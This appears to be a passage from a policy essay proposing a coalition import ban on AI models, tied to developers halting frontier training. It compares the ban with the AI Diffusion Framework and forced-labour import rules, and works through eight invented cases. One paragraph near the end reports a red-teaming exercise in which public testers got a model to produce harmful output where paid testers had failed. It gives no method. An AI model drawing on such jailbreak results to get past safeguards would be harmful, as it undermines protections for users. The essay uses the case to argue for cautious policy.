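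The Act has changed what companies sell to Americans. The BBC tested tomato paste marked as Italian and found Chinese tomatoes in products sold in Britain and the EU, but none in those sold in the United States. The largest Chinese makers of solar modules built separate production lines that use non-Chinese polysilicon for the American market. A laboratory could similarly train a harmless model under inspection for the coalition market and train its largest models elsewhere. The layered rule guards against this by certifying the whole developer and closing the test route to developers still above the limit.

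Enforcement can also weaken without any change in the law. CSIS found that customs stopped only 14 shipments under the Act in July 2025. Morgan Lewis' *Recent Trade Actions by US Government Signal Renewed Focus on Forced Labor* (2026) describes relatively few detentions over the following year and a renewed effort in June 2026. The coalition could publish each member's decisions every month so the others notice if one stops checking.

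### The AI Diffusion Framework as a layered rule

The AI Diffusion Framework, the American export rule of January 2025 with three groups of countries, was also a layered rule. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes how its limits on chips worked:

- Eighteen close allies could import advanced chips almost freely.
- Countries in the middle group could each import the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s through 2027. Small orders of up to about 1,700 didn't count.
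- Companies in the middle group that met strict security standards could go beyond the national cap, to about 320,000 by the end of 2027.
- Countries under American arms embargoes, such as China, faced a presumption of denial.

AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) resembles the layered rule above, with an exemption for small quantities, a presumption based on country and a way to earn better treatment. Its controls on model weights applied only to models that were both closed and above 10²⁶ FLOP, and companies based in the allied countries could still receive those models if they stored them securely. Eligibility also depended on where a company's ultimate parent was headquartered, so a company from elsewhere couldn't qualify through a subsidiary in an allied country. The controls also covered altered versions of controlled models.

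The country groups caused the most resentment. The rule put India, Israel and Switzerland in the same group as Yemen, and it left Poland and the Baltic states out of the top group despite their support for American security policy. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*, still favoured country groups but wanted more partners in the top group and a clear way to enter it. The rule allowed governments to negotiate higher caps but didn't mention moving up a group. A coalition can avoid this mistake by writing down what outsiders have to do to qualify. The layered rule does this for developers, and any state can join the coalition.

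The exemption for small orders applied to each company every year, so a buyer could set up several shell companies and collect a large number of chips. The layered rule exempts small models rather than small companies, so splitting a company doesn't help a developer qualify for the exemption. But officials should look at the whole corporate group when they check whether a developer has gone above 10²⁴ FLOP.

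The exemption for open weights created a different incentive. CSIS pointed out that a developer in the middle group could escape the controls by publishing its model, and that this might make China the leader of an alternative set of AI tools. Park (2026) reports that the White House's voluntary testing framework of August 2026 also leaves out open-weight models.

An exemption for open weights would be worse in an import ban, because a foreign laboratory could publish its most dangerous model and companies inside the coalition could legally build products on it. The layered rule has no such exemption, but as a practical concession it lets companies use free open-weight models that pass the test.

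The Trump administration withdrew the Diffusion Framework on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, so nobody found out how well it would have worked. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, cited the burden on companies and the harm to relations with dozens of countries reduced to "second-tier status". A coalition should expect the same complaints from its own businesses and from the governments it shuts out.

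### Eight cases

The table applies each scope to eight invented products. The origin scope is based on the location of the developer's head office and covers altered copies. The compute scope bars every product whose training compute exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP. The capability scope bars every product that exceeds the capability threshold, on the assumption that testers find every ability. The halt scope admits only products whose developers all hold verified halt status, with no cut-off date for older models.

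| Case | Dangerous? | Origin | Compute | Capability | Halt | Layered rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Frontier service** from a non-member laboratory that is still training larger models | Yes | Barred | Barred | Barred | Barred | Barred |
| **Translation model**, 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, from a small non-member firm | No | Barred | Admitted | Admitted | Barred until the firm applies | Admitted |
| **Distilled model**, 8 × 10²³ FLOP, from a non-member, very good at cyberattacks | Yes | Barred | Admitted | Barred | Barred | Barred after a test |
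| **Booking app** from a member, built on free non-member weights, 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | No | Barred | Barred | Admitted | Barred | Admitted after a test |
| **New model from an inspected laboratory** in a non-member, 5 × 10²³ FLOP | No | Barred | Admitted | Admitted | Admitted | Admitted |
| **The same laboratory's old model**, finished before it halted, 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes | Barred | Barred | Barred | Admitted | Barred after a test |
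| **Member's firm training abroad** without inspectors, 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Unknown | Admitted | Barred | Depends on the test | Barred | Barred |
| **Anonymous service**, whose seller won't name the developer | Unknown | Unclear | Unclear | Depends on the test | Barred | Barred until the seller names it |

The capability scope gets all six of the clear cases right, but only because the table assumes a perfect test. The layered rule gets them right too, and it needs testers only for the distilled model, the booking app and the old model. It also gives the frontier laboratory a reason to halt, which a capability test doesn't.

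The **distilled model** shows why the low compute threshold matters. A ban that starts at 10²⁴ FLOP would miss it, whereas the layered rule requires it to be tested. As training becomes more efficient, an equally dangerous model will probably need less than 10²² FLOP. Officials could then stop it only if they learned of it and called it in for testing.

Drafters who care about exclusion and those who care about pressure will disagree about the **booking app**. It can't attack anyone, and its maker pays the foreign laboratory nothing. But each company that builds on free weights adds to the laboratory's reputation and may become a paying customer later. If the laboratory starts charging for its licence, the layered rule closes the test route, and the app's maker has to switch models even though the app is no more dangerous than before. That result is odd, but it seems acceptable in return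 for cutting off the laboratory's income, provided the maker gets time to switch.

The rule should treat the **inspected laboratory**'s two models, one old and one new, differently. An origin test bars both, and a test based on verified halt obligations admits both unless the drafter adds a cut-off date. The layered rule admits the new model and sends the old one to the testers, who find it too dangerous.

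In the case of the **member's firm training abroad**, an origin test based on head offices errs in the opposite direction, admitting a model that no inspector has seen. The firm has also trained above the limit for its own country's developers. The layered rule treats the model as coming from outside and doesn't let it in through the test route, so the firm gains nothing by training abroad.

The **anonymous service** might well be harmless, and its seller could be hiding only a cheap supplier. But if the coalition let sellers withhold the developer's name and go straight to a test, uncertified frontier laboratories would sell through anonymous middlemen.

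In practice, the layered rule would make mistakes, because each way to lift the ban is also a way for a dangerous model to get in. Suppose inspectors wrongly certify 5% of cheating developers and testers miss 20% of dangerous models. A cheating developer with a dangerous model who could try both routes would succeed 24% of the time (1 − 0.95 × 0.8), if the errors were independent. For AI that controls power grids or other critical systems, the coalition could require both a certificate and a passed test, which would reduce the figure to 1%. This stricter requirement would exclude most products, but only a few would need to meet it.

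### Who moves the lines, and how quickly

If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, it falls about threefold during a six-month delay. A coalition that had to negotiate and ratify every change to its rule would always be behind. Existing law has faster procedures. Under the Montreal Protocol, members who can't reach consensus can tighten limits on already controlled chemicals by a two-thirds vote, and the change normally binds all members six months later. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission change the Act's compute threshold on its own unless the Parliament or the member governments object within three months.

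The coalition could let a technical office lower the 10²² line on its own, with a similar right for members to object. The office should have to keep the line at or below a tenth of the smallest amount of compute used to train any model that has failed the capability test. The distilled model in the table failed at 8 × 10²³ FLOP, so the line could be as high as 8 × 10²² and doesn't have to move. If a model trained with 5 × 10²² FLOP failed next year, the line would have to drop to 5 × 10²¹. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold each year, this margin gives officials about a year before equally dangerous models can be trained with compute at the old line.

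A fixed timetable would be more predictable. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy suggested one for chips, in which the licence-free allowance would start at about 300 H100s and double each year for three years. But for a threshold that has to fall over time, a timetable would keep extending the ban to small, harmless software even if no small model had turned out to be dangerous.

A lowered threshold should apply to new models within about a month. Sellers of existing models could have six months to submit them for testing. The office also needs the power to replace leaked test questions immediately.

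Changes to the capability threshold should require a vote, because the threshold determines which dangers members will accept. Relaxing a limit should be harder than tightening one, because nobody can recall a dangerous open-weight model that was admitted by mistake. A member that thinks a tighter limit is unnecessary loses access to some products while it argues its case.

### How the limits end

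Finke found that none of the comparable treaties on weapons and the environment sets conditions for the whole treaty to lapse. Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties couldn't agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

Five years is a reasonable term for the treaty, but its thresholds have to be revised much more often, on a separate schedule. Over five years, the compute needed for a given ability would fall about 240-fold at the slowest estimated rate and 100,000-fold if it fell tenfold each year.

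The conditions for relaxing the limits are hard to write. Finke rates a fixed date as easy to verify but inaccurate, because the danger may not have passed by then. Progress in safety research is a more accurate condition but harder to verify. In one project, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get a model to produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A coalition that had relied on the first result would have relaxed its limits too early. Counting harmful incidents is easier, but anyone who wanted the limits to stay could cause a few on purpose.

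Finke would also let a state withdraw with four months' notice after extraordinary events, such as an outside country catching up with the leading members. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken roughly four months. But Finke assumed that China and the NATO countries had all signed. In a coalition of middle powers, the leading countries would be outside from the first day, so any member could invoke such a clause immediately. The clause would need a narrower trigger, such as an armed attack or a finding that several members had broken the halt.

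The import ban should end on the same day as the halt obligations. After that, members' own developers could train large models again, and the ban would only shield them from foreign competitors doing the same.
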